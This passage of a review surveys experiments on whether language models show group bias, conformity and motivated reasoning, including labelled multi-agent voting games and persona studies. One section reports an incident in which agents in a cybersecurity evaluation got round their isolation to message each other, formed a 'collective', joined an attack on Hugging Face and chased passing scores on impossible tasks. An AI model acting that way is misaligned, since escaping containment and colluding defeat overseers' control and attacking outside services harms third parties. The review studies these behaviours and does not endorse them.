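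### Choosing a like-minded source

Agreement can matter more than a group label. In *Mind the (Belief) Gap*, Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea (2025) simulated a 1966 experiment by Rokeach and Mezei in which each participant discussed an issue with four other people. Two agreed with the participant and two disagreed, and each pair included one person of the participant's race and one of another race. The participant then chose two of the four to have coffee or work with.

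Random choice would select the two who agreed about 17% of the time. People chose them 20 to 40% of the time in a campus version and about 60% in a workplace version. GPT-3.5 chose them 93% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 67% and Llama-3-70B 66%. The models still strongly favored agreement when the researchers replaced race with arbitrary groups such as A and B. An arbitrary label may therefore have little influence when a model also has information about its peers' beliefs.

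Another of their experiments comes closer than choosing company to testing whether agents accept a claim. Agents learned about four sources, which agreed with them politically either 80% or 20% of the time and were accurate on an unrelated task either 80% or 50% of the time. The task was to say whether a sentence contained a "Merlin" pattern, which the researchers had assigned at random. The agents then picked a source to consult. The table shows how often they picked a like-minded but less accurate source over an accurate one that mostly disagreed with them politically.

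| Model | No instruction | Reminded to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 71.8% | 66.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.6% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.8% | 64.5% |

This apparent preference for agreement over accuracy could arise because the agents had not worked out which sources were accurate. The sources differed by 60 points in agreement and only 30 in accuracy, so the political difference was much easier to notice in a short series of trials. The reminder, which resembles the accuracy instructions in Kunda's review, helped one model considerably and another hardly at all.

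Borah and colleagues also had groups of four agents discuss whether political news was true. All-Democrat and all-Republican groups became less accurate after the discussion. Mixed groups ended up 7 to 17 points more accurate than single-party groups, depending on the model and party. But mixed groups start with more disagreement, and hearing both sides could help even if the agents ignored party. The study also had no groups without party identities, so the fall in accuracy may partly come from the discussion itself, in which the agents had to try to persuade each other.

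### How the effects compare with those in people

Soffer and colleagues describe the in-group effect as much smaller in models than in people, but the experiment on people by Abrams and colleagues had no neutral baseline, so only the gap between in-group and out-group can be compared. For models with colours, that gap was 12 points, which is much smaller than the 50 points when students answered aloud but somewhat larger than the gap of about 7 when they answered in private.

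Even this comparison is rough, because the models answered exam questions as well as judging lines, and the researchers kept only questions that each model had already answered correctly. Models are also not generally less susceptible than people. In the visual tasks, as the majority grew, some models chose its wrong answer almost every time, whereas people's error rates usually level off at 30 to 40%.

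It is harder to say how the newest models would behave, because the four main studies tested open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters, together with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which ignored bare labels when Chen asked them to divide points. The trend with size suggests that stronger models would conform less. In tests by Soffer and colleagues without labels or allies, models of at least 27 billion parameters followed the wrong majority on 7.1% of questions, compared with 27.8% for those of 4 billion or fewer. But Bellina and colleagues found that larger models resisted mainly on easy images and remained susceptible on images at the limit of their ability. A newer model could therefore appear to ignore group labels on these exam questions and still follow its group on harder ones.

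## Do interacting models divide by label or by architecture?

The scripted peers in most of the conformity experiments could not react to the model or to each other. When several models exchange messages, alliances can form and change. If the models come from different developers, agents may side with peers that carry the same label, or with peers that run on the same kind of model and therefore write and reason alike.

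*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a preprint of September 2026, separates these causes by giving agents false labels. The researchers put 9, 12 or 25 agents into a game together. The agents ran on open-weight models from three, four or five families: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and, in the largest groups only, GLM. In every round, each agent cast a vote, chose two peers and sent them a short message along with its vote. There were two games:

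- In Leader Election, the agents had to agree on a representative, who needed at least three quarters of the votes. Agents could vote for themselves.
- In Exclusion, the agents voted to remove one another, and each removal took about two thirds of the votes. The group won once no more agents remained than the smallest family had at the start.

The group had 20 rounds, or 30 for Exclusion with 25 agents. Neither game had a correct answer, and the instructions did not reward agents for supporting their own family. In some groups all families were the same size, while in others one family had more agents than the rest. The researchers ran each combination 50 times and changed only the labels:

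- Without labels, agents knew each other only by number.
- With true labels, each agent saw its own model family and those of its peers.
- With shuffled labels, every agent carried the name of a family that was not its own, and its peers saw the same false name.
- With colours, words such as "teal" and "coral" replaced the family names. In one version each colour stood for one family, and in another each colour covered agents from at least two families.

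### From votes to factions

To find out who sided with whom, the researchers turned each game into a graph, with agents as points and links between them. A link from one agent to another is stronger the more often the second agent's next vote matched the vote the first had sent it. A standard algorithm that does not use the labels then searches the graph for communities, meaning sets of agents with stronger links to each other than to everyone else.

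The researchers then compared these communities with the labels using adjusted mutual information, a score that is 1 if the two ways of dividing the agents are identical and about 0 if they match no better than chance. They also checked whether links were stronger between agents with the same label. They used the term "factionalism" only when both measures passed their statistical tests.

The graph partly reflects whom agents chose to write to. To find communities, the researchers counted matching votes, but they did not link agents that never wrote to each other. A faction can therefore appear because agents mostly contact peers with their own label, even if peers with other labels would have persuaded them just as easily.

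Factions formed in all 24 experiments with true or shuffled family names and in none of the 12 without labels. The table gives the scores for groups with equal-sized families.

| Labels shown | Communities compared with | Election, 9 agents | Election, 12 | Election, 25 | Exclusion, 9 agents | Exclusion, 12 | Exclusion, 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | True family | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
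| True families | True family | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Shuffled families | Label | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Shuffled families | True family | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled colours | Colour | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

### Why shuffled labels separate the two causes

With true labels, two Qwen agents share both a label and a model, so either could explain why they vote together. After the labels are shuffled, a Qwen agent labelled "Gemma" shares its label with some agents and its model with others. The researchers compared the same communities with the groupings by label and by model, and the communities matched the labels far better.

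The true families passed the tests in only two of the 12 experiments with shuffled names, both with nine agents in families of four, three and two. If every agent in such a group gets a false name, all the members of one family must get the same one, so the groupings by name and by true family overlap.

The colours show that factions do not depend on the reputation of names such as Qwen or GPT. The agents also mostly accepted their false names. When asked which family they belonged to, they repeated the false label in 78% of answers and gave their true family in 11%. Without any label, they named their family correctly only 35% of the time.

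Architecture may still have some influence. In Leader Election with nine agents, the score for colours was 0.43 when each colour matched one model family and 0.28 when colours and families were mixed. A model cannot recognise a colour as false, so this drop suggests that sharing a model can strengthen a faction that formed around a label. But in Exclusion the same change raised the score from 0.82 to 0.95, so the evidence is inconsistent.

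The effect also depends on which models take part. In groups without Gemma, factions still formed around the labels, but the score for true labels in Leader Election with nine agents fell from 0.53 to 0.27. Since these model families probably learned from overlapping text, their agreement does not show that the effect is independent of training.

### Writing style and peers' votes

Even without labels, agents might recognise members of their own model family by their writing style. To test this, the researchers measured how well each agent's model predicted the other agents' messages. Models predicted messages from their own family slightly better, whether or not the agents had labels. This was still true when the labels were shuffled, but the factions no longer matched the true families, so similarity of style cannot explain them.

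A second test took the prompt that an agent had received in a given round and measured how much probability its model gave to each peer's vote. Votes from peers with the same label were more probable, even when the labels were shuffled. However, the prompt included the messages that the agent had received, so peers with the same label could have had an advantage simply because they wrote to it more often. The pattern also varied between models. In Exclusion, GPT-OSS showed this advantage with shuffled labels but not with true ones.

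### What the labels cost

Labels made the groups worse at cooperating. On average, true labels lowered the success rate from 96% to 81%, and the groups used 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens (the words and word fragments that models write). The average success rates leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, where hardly any group succeeded even without labels. The table shows how unevenly the failures were distributed.

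| Game | Agents | No labels | True labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% | 86% | 96% |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99% | 84% | 85% |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 89% | 95% |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% | 50% | 58% |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% | 0% | 0% |

Factions could cause this. With 12 agents in four equal families, a leader needs nine votes but has only three agents in its own family. Three whole families would have to agree on one candidate, and if each holds out for its own, the group runs out of time. Factions may not explain the whole effect, though, because the labels also gave the agents something extra to discuss.

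### A task with right answers

Agents fail these games only by not agreeing in time. To add questions with correct answers, the researchers combined Leader Election with GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Each agent stated its own answer in every round, and the elected leader's answer counted as the group's.

Factions again formed only with labels, and when the labels were wrong, the factions mostly followed the false names. With true labels, success fell from 82% to 75% in groups of nine and from 72% to 64% in groups of 12. This is weaker evidence about belief than it may seem, because a group also failed if it elected nobody, and the researchers built the graph from votes for a leader, not from answers to the question.

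Two of the quoted games illustrate the difference. In one, a GPT-OSS agent labelled "Gemma" kept its correct answer but voted for another "Gemma" because it was "similar to me". The group never elected a leader. In the other, which used true labels, a Qwen agent had the correct answer but voted for a Qwen peer with a wrong one, on the grounds that Qwen models are usually reliable. Two Qwen peers then sent it arguments for the wrong answer, and it changed its mind. The group elected the peer that the agent had voted for and got the question wrong.

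The researchers say that in the second game, the label determined first whom the agent backed and then what it answered. But the agent may equally have found the arguments convincing. Both messages it received in that round came from Qwen agents, so it could have weighed them fairly and still reached a biased conclusion from one-sided evidence.

### Labels as a convenient way to coordinate

Agents might also use labels without preferring their own group. A dozen agents who must agree on one name need a way to narrow the options, and "let's all back the Qwen candidate" is a simple proposal. On this instrumental explanation, the label helps the agents agree, and any other visible division would work too.

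The messages give it some support. No agent mentioned a model family in games without labels, but 32 to 62% of messages did in games with true labels, depending on the game and the family sizes. When the researchers shuffled the labels, words such as "team" and "collaborative" became more common. One agent labelled "Nemotron" reasoned in the first round of Exclusion that it did not yet know the others' strategies, so it could try to coordinate with other Nemotron agents. Other messages sound more partisan. A Qwen agent labelled "Gpt" wrote that supporting a Qwen candidate "weakens our collective influence".

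The researchers designed the games to give agents no explicit reason to coordinate by label, but Exclusion gives them an implicit one. The group wins when the number of remaining agents falls to the size of the smallest family. When all families are the same size, any one of them is therefore an obvious choice for who should stay. This might be why factions were so much stronger in Exclusion than in Leader Election, and why colours produced factions in Exclusion at least as well as family names did.

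Groups without labels agreed sooner, so if agents used labels to coordinate, the labels worked poorly. But labels could help three agents agree and still make agreement harder for twelve. A small initial preference could also grow as agents copy it, as Chen's scripted histories suggest, because agents there copied whatever pattern of favouritism they had read about. Labelling everyone except the agent under study could test the coordination explanation. An agent that uses labels only to coordinate should still back one of them, while an agent that favours its own group would have no group to favour.

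### Five hundred turns with a single model

In the preprint *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) removed differences in architecture by running all 20 agents in each simulation on the same model. Ten agents were in a group called Kappa and ten in a group called Tilon. In each of 500 turns, the program paired one agent with a random partner, and the agent chose to compliment or criticise the partner, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral or gossip about someone else.

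Fixed rules converted these actions into trust scores, which started at 0.5 and could range from 0 to 1. A compliment, for example, raised each agent's trust in the other by 0.15. Agents saw their current trust scores before they acted, so early favours could influence later ones.

Lee ran this 20 times for each of six models in three conditions. Agents could not see their partners' groups in the first condition but could in the second. The third added scarcity by letting each agent cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its own turns. The table shows how much more agents trusted their own group than the other group at the end.

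| Model | Labels hidden | Labels visible | Labels visible, scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | −0.003 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| Falcon 3 10B | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | −0.003 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.002 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.006 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.005 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

Visible labels produced a gap in all six models. Every agent in a simulation had the same weights, so architecture cannot explain which agents trusted each other. Agents cannot favour a group they cannot identify, so the absence of a gap without labels is less informative than Lee suggests.

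The gap came from small differences in kindness. When labels were visible, agents more often complimented their own group and stayed neutral towards the other, but they did not criticise or gossip more. In one example from Qwen3, a Kappa agent trusted two partners equally but complimented the Kappa partner and gave the Tilon partner a neutral greeting. Lee points out that someone who only counted how often agents chose each action would miss this bias.

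Scarcity did not increase the gap in any model, although theories of group conflict predict that competition for resources should. The design is partly responsible, because an agent that has used up its allowance treats everyone more alike. Only one agent acted in each of the 500 turns, so each agent made only about 25 choices, or slightly more than one per peer.

Lee tested whether the models were just doing what the prompt seemed to want by openly describing competition between the groups in one version. Four of the six models showed a weaker effect. Lee concludes that the models were not just complying, but three of those four now gave compliments in 98 to 99% of turns, which left almost no room for favouritism.

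Lee also asked the models for a one-sentence reason for each action. When labels were visible, 7 to 31% of the reasons mentioned a group, compared with about 1% or less when labels were hidden. Lee describes this as deliberate reasoning about groups. However, the models had to state the action before the reason, so the written reason could not have influenced the choice.

### What a bias could do to a population

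These experiments observe how agents treat each other. In an October 2026 preprint, Caticha and colleagues instead built a group bias into simple mathematical agents and calculated what would happen to a population of 100.

In their model, one agent at a time tells another its opinion on an issue. The listener updates both its own opinion and its trust in the speaker. It learns from speakers it trusts and moves away from the opinions of those it distrusts, and agreement builds trust. Each agent also has one of two arbitrary labels, A or B. For a biased listener, the label changes how much the speaker seems to agree with it:

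perceived agreement = actual agreement + b × g

Here b is the strength of the bias, and g is +1 if the two agents share a label and −1 if they do not. This is a simple version of motivated processing, because the same message counts for more or less depending on who sends it. Four kinds of population emerged:

- With little or no bias, agents still split into two hostile camps, but the camps had nothing to do with the labels.
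- When many agents favoured their own label, the camps followed the labels, and so did opinions.
- When the bias was strong but fewer agents had it, trust followed the labels while opinions mostly did not.
- When many agents favoured the other label, they distrusted their own group, and no consistent camps formed.

The share of agents that are biased can matter more than the strength of their bias. On a scale from −1 to 1, the link between labels and opinions was about 0.60 when all agents had a bias of 0.5, but only 0.03 when half of them had a bias of 1, even after a million interactions per pair.

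The first result shows that camps can form without any group bias, so a division among real models is not evidence of such bias. To establish bias, researchers have to show that the division follows the labels, as the comparison with shuffled labels did.

Caticha and colleagues used a language model only to check the rules for updating opinions and trust. Its opinions changed in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 measurements, and its trust did so in 86.0% of 712. These checks did not involve group labels, so the researchers' own model shows what a bias of this kind would do, but not that language models have it.

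### The Hugging Face incident

A striking example of agents acting as a group outside the laboratory comes from July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI testing organisation METR, describes what the agents wrote. METR had access to more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

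The agents often sound as if they identify with a group. One reacted to the message board with "We've found other agents!" Some risked their own task by running experiments to gather information for what they called the "collective". Agents with the same task formed "exact task teams" with their "exact duplicates". They also developed norms for working together, using terms such as HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments.

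None of this can show that a group identity caused their reasoning. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they all had the same goal of getting a passing score anyway. Sharing information helped each of them do that, so they had reason to cooperate even without any attachment to the group. The word "collective" may have been just a convenient name for the arrangement.

The agents' sacrifices seem to be better evidence of loyalty because they carried a personal risk, but some of the agents had little to lose. According to METR, these agents believed that the scoring system would disqualify them anyway.

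METR's analysis covered only agents that had used the message board, so it offers no comparison with similar agents that never met a group. The investigators had so much text that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. To attribute the agents' reasoning to a shared identity, someone would have to repeat the situation with the same goal and information but no mention of a collective.

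## Do political and professional identities bias a model's judgment?

"Republican" and "prosecutor" differ from Blue and Kappa because models have learned a great deal from human writing about what Republicans think and what prosecutors do. When a prompt assigns one of these identities, the model's answers may reflect that knowledge, its existing leaning, and any effect of belonging to the group. Hu and colleagues' experiment with partisan Twitter posts also showed that political text can make a model more biased. Researchers can still measure the induced effect, but it is harder to tell how much each of these factors contributes to it.

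### A model told that it is a Republican

In the preprint *Persona Setting Pitfall*, Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) measured how far GPT-4o agreed with 12 political statements. Six expressed Republican values, for example that a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker. The other six expressed Democratic values, for example that possessing marijuana for personal use should not be a crime. The researchers put each statement to the model in 100 separate conversations and scored its answers from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). They then repeated this after telling the model that it was a Democrat or a Republican, with a sentence about how much the government should do. The last column of the table is the first score minus the second.

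| Assigned identity | Democratic statements | Republican statements | Lean towards Democratic statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.43 | −1.53 | 3.96 |
| Democrat | 2.84 | −2.54 | 5.38 |
| Republican | −0.54 | 0.90 | −1.44 |

Dong and colleagues present the Republican identity as a way to correct the model's bias because it shrank the gap between the two kinds of statement from 3.96 to 1.44 points. But it also turned a large Democratic lean into a smaller Republican one, a swing of 5.4 points. Telling the model not to discriminate between political stances reduced the gap only to 3.00.

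The original lean toward Democratic statements persisted in some cases. When the researchers told GPT-4o that it was both a Democrat and a Republican, it scored 2.03 on Democratic statements and −1.56 on Republican ones, close to its scores with no identity. Telling it that it was a political independent also left the lean in place. The Republican identity had a weaker effect on Google's Gemini, which mildly rejected both kinds of statement, the Republican ones slightly more.

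Dong and colleagues also conclude that out-group bias is at least as strong as in-group bias. They measure in-group bias as the rise in agreement with the assigned party's statements, and out-group bias as the fall in agreement with the other party's. For the Democratic identity, the rise was 0.41 points and the fall 1.02. However, GPT-4o already scored 2.43 on Democratic statements, so that score could rise by only 0.57 before reaching the top of the scale, while its score on Republican statements could fall by 1.47. The rise and the fall were each about 70% of the maximum possible for the Democratic identity and about 55% for the Republican identity, so the two biases are about equal when measured this way.

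Most of the effect comes from the party's name. "You are a Republican" on its own raised agreement with Republican statements by 2.59 points and lowered agreement with Democratic ones by 3.24, slightly more than the full prompt did. The sentence about small government and free markets, without the name, moved the scores by only 0.47 and 0.87. That sentence does not mention abortion or marijuana, so the model must have supplied the rest of the Republican programme from its training, which it could not do for Group Blue.

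These are statements of value, so a model that changes its answer has not necessarily made a mistake. One robustness check came closer to a question of fact by rewording the statements as claims about the parties, such as "A republican believes that no one can feel naturally homosexual." Whether Republicans believe something does not depend on who is answering, yet the Republican identity still raised agreement with claims about Republicans by 1.20 points and lowered agreement with claims about Democrats by 2.54. This might be a bias in judging facts, but the model may also have ignored the first few words and rated its agreement with the view itself.

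Gender gave less consistent results. Without an identity, GPT-4o rejected hostile statements about women (−2.58) more firmly than hostile statements about men (−1.06). The prompt "Suppose you are a man" brought the two scores much closer, to −2.08 and −1.80. "Suppose you are a woman" made the model less opposed to hostile statements about men, as in-group favouritism would predict. But it also made the model slightly less opposed to hostile statements about women, its assigned group, which is the opposite of that prediction.

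*I Am Not Them* (Dong, Zhunis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier preprint from the same team, used a similar method to study individualism and collectivism in six languages. It reports that out-group bias was on average three times as large as in-group bias. However, its prompts told the model which values to hold, for instance that it attached far more importance to individualism, so agreement with individualist statements shows little more than that the model followed the prompt. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that a persona is an experimental condition and does not show that a model has a stable political identity.

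### Lawyers' summaries of court decisions

*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) tested whether an identity changes how a model handles evidence, which a political questionnaire cannot show. OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarised 200 decisions by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half from criminal law and half from private law. Each model summarised every decision four times, once with no role and once in each of three legal roles. In criminal cases, the roles were judge, prosecutor and defence attorney.

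The prompt instructed only the judge and the prosecutor to be balanced. The judge had to be impartial, and the prosecutor had to consider facts both for and against guilt, as Swiss law requires. Both then had to summarise the facts before giving the legal argument. The defence attorney had to start with arguments that supported the client, add the facts that backed them up, and rebut likely counterarguments.

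To measure selection, the researchers had GPT-4o extract the facts from each decision and label each one as favourable, unfavourable or neutral for the defence. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model then checked which facts appeared in each summary. The score is

favourability = share of favourable facts included − share of unfavourable facts included

They scored the court's legal reasoning in the same way. The table gives the results for criminal cases in percentage points, averaged over several versions of the analysis. Higher numbers are better for the defence.

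| Role | Facts, checked by GPT-4o | Facts, checked by DeepSeek | Reasoning, checked by GPT-4o | Reasoning, checked by DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.7 | 4.8 | −4.4 | −6.1 |
| Judge | 2.6 | 3.0 | −7.1 | −9.7 |
| Prosecutor | 0.1 | 1.9 | −9.3 | −10.5 |
| Defence attorney | 1.2 | 4.1 | −2.5 | −3.6 |

Cho and colleagues emphasise the selection of facts, but their results for facts fit their account less well than their results for legal reasoning. For facts, summaries written with no role favoured the defence more than the defence attorney's did. For legal reasoning, as expected from the roles, the defence attorney's summaries favoured the defence most and the prosecutor's least.

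The best comparison is between the judge and the prosecutor, because both prompts asked for balance and set out the same steps. The prosecutor's summaries were less favourable to the defence in all four columns, by 0.8 to 2.5 points. This supports the claim that a role can influence selection even when the prompt asks for balance, but the effect is small. The scores also varied by more than this between versions of the analysis. In private-law cases, the two checking models often disagreed about which side a summary favoured.

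Summaries written in an attorney's role also included fewer facts overall than those written in a judge's role or with no role, which the researchers interpret as selective omission. The prompts may be a simpler explanation, because the judge's prompt asked for the facts, while the attorneys' prompts asked only for facts that supported their arguments. o1's summaries averaged 670 words in the defence role and 380 in the judge's role, so lack of space does not explain the omission.

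Three people with Swiss legal training saw a much larger difference when they rated summaries of ten cases. They judged all of o1's defence-attorney summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. A difference of a few points in the selection of facts can't easily explain a gap this large, so the raters may have been responding mostly to the summaries' arguments, which the defence attorney's prompt had asked for. The next section considers obedience to a role as a separate explanation.

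Cho and colleagues worry that a model might infer a lawyer's role from earlier conversations and slant its summaries without being asked. Their experiment did not test this, because it explicitly assigned every role to the model rather than the user. A model that adopts its user's side may just be sycophantic. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates the effect of the user's identity from that of the model's persona by varying what users reveal about their politics independently of the persona.

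### Four political experiments without a persona

In these studies, the prompt told the model who it was. Pate and colleagues left that out and asked whether the cues that produce motivated reasoning in people would work on a model with no assigned identity. Their preprint, which first appeared in January 2026 with seven models and now covers ten, repeats four experiments that had 8,558 human participants in total:

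| Policies | What the experimenters varied | Conditions | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy law of 2007 | Which parties supported it, and what participants expected to justify | 15 | 1,070 |
| Fracking; carbon nanotubes | Politicised science, warnings and corrections | 12 | 2,339 |
| Oil drilling; the DREAM Act on young immigrants | Strength of arguments, and how divided the parties were | 26 | 1,292 |
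| Tax cuts; an education bill | Party support, party division and personal importance | 20 | 3,857 |

The drilling experiment by Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) has a clear party cue. Participants read strong and weak arguments for and against a policy. Some learned nothing about the parties. Others learned where the parties stood and were told either that the parties were far apart or that they were not. People moved towards their own party's position only when told that the parties were far apart. They also rated their party's arguments as stronger in that case, which is selective reasoning of the kind Kunda described.

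In the energy experiment, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook (2014) tried to encourage accuracy by leading people to expect that they would have to justify their opinions, but this did not change people's views of the law. In the fracking experiment by Bolsen and Druckman (2015), however, an accuracy prompt combined with a correction restored some of the support lost after people read politicised claims about the science.

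Pate and colleagues gave models the original texts and questions. They reduced the samples proportionally, keeping at least 44 responses per condition, for a total of 3,574 attempted responses per model. They tested two models each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Qwen, one trained to reason at length and one not.

### Comparing the pattern with people's

The researchers calculated each model's average answer in every condition and checked whether the conditions came in the same order as they did for people. They measured this with Kendall's tau. For every pair of conditions, the model and the human participants either agree or disagree about which one produced the higher score, and

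tau = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) ÷ all pairs

if there are no ties. A tau of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relationship. If party cues and accuracy prompts affected a model as they affect people, tau should be clearly positive.

No model showed a strong positive correlation with people's opinions in any of the four experiments. In this main test, the models gave only numbers. An appendix repeats it with the five models not trained to reason at length, this time asking them to write out their reasoning before answering. These are the results:

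| Model | Energy law | Fracking, nanotubes | Drilling, DREAM Act | Tax cuts, education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.38 | 0.09 | missing | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.29 | 0.02 | −0.41 | 0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.12 | missing | missing | 0.03 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.38 | 0.33 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.22 | 0.31 | −0.16 | −0.05 |

Only one of these values is statistically significant, and it is negative. Reasoning first did not bring the models' opinions closer to people's.

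The four columns are not equally strong evidence against motivated reasoning, and the result for the energy law is better described as inconclusive than negative. That experiment has only 14 conditions to compare with the control, so tau would have to reach about 0.4 before chance became an unlikely explanation. GPT-4o mini and Mixtral came close, agreeing with people on about 69% of pairs. In the first version of the preprint, which used a different rank correlation, the results for o3-mini and Mixtral were significant until the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

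The fracking experiment mentions no parties, and nearly all the models supported the technologies in every condition, which left little variation to compare. The tax and education experiment is more informative because it is the largest and because it reversed the parties' usual positions in some conditions, so knowing what each party normally supports was not enough to follow the cue. Correlations in this experiment are close to zero.

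The negative values for drilling and the DREAM Act may come from differences between the two topics. In the first version, models tended to become more favourable to drilling and less favourable to the DREAM Act after reading arguments. This would happen if a model started out strongly against drilling and strongly for the DREAM Act, and arguments on both sides made it more moderate. Tau compares conditions across both topics, so a difference between the topics could hide a smaller effect of the party cue within each.

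Models' ratings of the arguments were somewhat closer to people's. In the version with written reasoning, the ratings of four of the five models correlated significantly with people's in the drilling experiment, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.49. But most models did not reliably rate the strong arguments above the weak ones, even when the text mentioned no parties, which makes them poor subjects for testing whether party loyalty distorts that judgment.

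Data leakage is a smaller concern here than in the minimal-group experiments. All four human studies appeared between 2013 and 2016, so their findings may be in the models' training data. But if the models had reproduced those findings, their results would have matched the human pattern, and they did not.

### Adding demographic profiles

In a second appendix test, Pate and colleagues gave models profiles drawn from the original participants' demographics, including age, race, income, ideology, and party affiliation and its strength. The profiles changed the models' answers but did not make them resemble people's. Every correlation was below 0.24 and none was significant.

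The researchers ran this test only on the fracking experiment, mainly because two of the others do not report their participants' demographics. The fracking experiment is the only one of the four without party endorsements, so a model playing a committed Republican was not told what Republicans thought about fracking. The result could suggest that even a model assigned a party does not reason like a partisan, but the test could not show whether assigning a party makes a model respond to party cues.

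### Refusals and other gaps

Testing ten models in four experiments should give 40 correlations with people's opinions, but 18 are missing from the main test because models declined to answer too often in at least one condition. Only GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5 7B have results for all four experiments. Two of the newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, have none, so the main finding doesn't cover them.

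The refusals also depended on the cues. In the energy experiment, Claude 3 Haiku failed to answer only in the conditions with a directional goal, where participants expected to justify their party affiliation. A model without a persona has no affiliation to justify, so declining is sensible. In the drilling experiment, several models mostly declined in the control condition, which gave them no information about the policy. That experiment's analysis compares every other condition with the control, so those refusals were enough to remove a model's results entirely.

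The models that did answer are mostly small or old. Mistral's Small model dates from March 2026, but GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku date from 2024, and the Qwen models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Chen's point-sharing experiments showed that a newer model can respond to the same label very differently from an older one.

Where the original studies report results by party, Pate and colleagues compared the models with Democratic participants, because earlier research had found that most models lean left. Dong and colleagues' baseline scores support that finding about the models' values. But a model can share Democratic values without identifying with the party, and GPT-4o gave much the same answers when told that it was an independent. If a model does not treat the Democrats as its own side, there is no reason to expect it to follow their endorsement as a Democrat would.

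All ten models had also been through post-training, which often teaches assistants to avoid taking political sides, so the results do not show how a purely pretrained model would respond to a party cue. The paper calls the models "base LLMs", but this means only that they have no persona.

### When an identity matters and a party cue does not

Pate and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies, including Cho's, in which personas did produce something like motivated reasoning. They suggest that the effect may depend entirely on the persona, which would make their negative result less surprising. A party's endorsement gives people a directional goal because they already belong to a party, but a model without a party has no side to take when it reads "Democrats support this bill." Such a model could show no motivated reasoning in any of the four experiments and still weigh evidence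 selectively once a prompt gave it a side.

If political and professional identities bias a model's judgment, researchers who use models without personas to predict how voters will respond to a campaign will miss the effect of partisanship. Developers who test an assistant without assigning it a role will learn little about how it would judge evidence as a party's adviser or a prosecutor's assistant.

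Party cues can still affect models without an identity. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) cites Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), who found that a party cue changed whether models labelled the same statement as positive or negative. It also cites Park and Kim (2025), who found that adding a news outlet's name to an unchanged article moved models' ratings of the article's political bias towards the outlet's reputation. Models therefore do respond to political sources, even though Pate and colleagues did not find that they respond as humans do.

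These studies also do not show that an identity causes the bias, because they never vary the identity and the party's endorsement together. Dong and colleagues assigned the model a party but did not say what that party endorsed. Pate and colleagues supplied endorsements without assigning a party, except in the fracking test, where they assigned a party without supplying endorsements. A better experiment would assign a model to each party in turn, give it the same proposal and evidence, and change only which party supports the proposal. If the model favoured the proposal more when its assigned party supported it, whichever party that was, then neither its original lean nor its knowledge of the parties' usual positions could fully explain the result. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* uses this type of design, in which models with different political personas read posts on X and the researchers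 vary which Spanish party leader appears as the author.

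## Is it motivated reasoning or something simpler?

A model that supports a proposal only when its assigned party does has let a group change its answer, but that alone does not show motivated reasoning. A claim of motivated reasoning needs three marks beyond a changed answer:

- The model scrutinises equally strong evidence unequally, depending on whether the result is welcome.
- The difference favours the group's interest, so it reverses if the experimenter moves the model to a rival group.
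- The model's conclusion departs from what the evidence warrants.

Most experiments with group labels don't test for all three marks of motivated reasoning. When Soffer and colleagues showed a model seven Blue peers who all chose option C, Group Blue had nothing to gain from C being right, and the peers gave no arguments for the model to scrutinise. Four simpler explanations could account for a changed answer, and the table compares them with motivated reasoning on the three marks.

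| Explanation | Unequal scrutiny | Direction follows the group's interest | Conclusion departs from the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trust in better sources | Yes, by source | No, it follows presumed reliability | Only if the presumption is unreasonable |
| Obedience to an assigned role | If the role calls for it | If the role calls for it | Yes, but on request |
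| Copying a visible norm | Not needed | No, it follows what members do | Sometimes |
| Shallow word association | Not needed | No, it follows matching words | Sometimes |

### Trust in better sources

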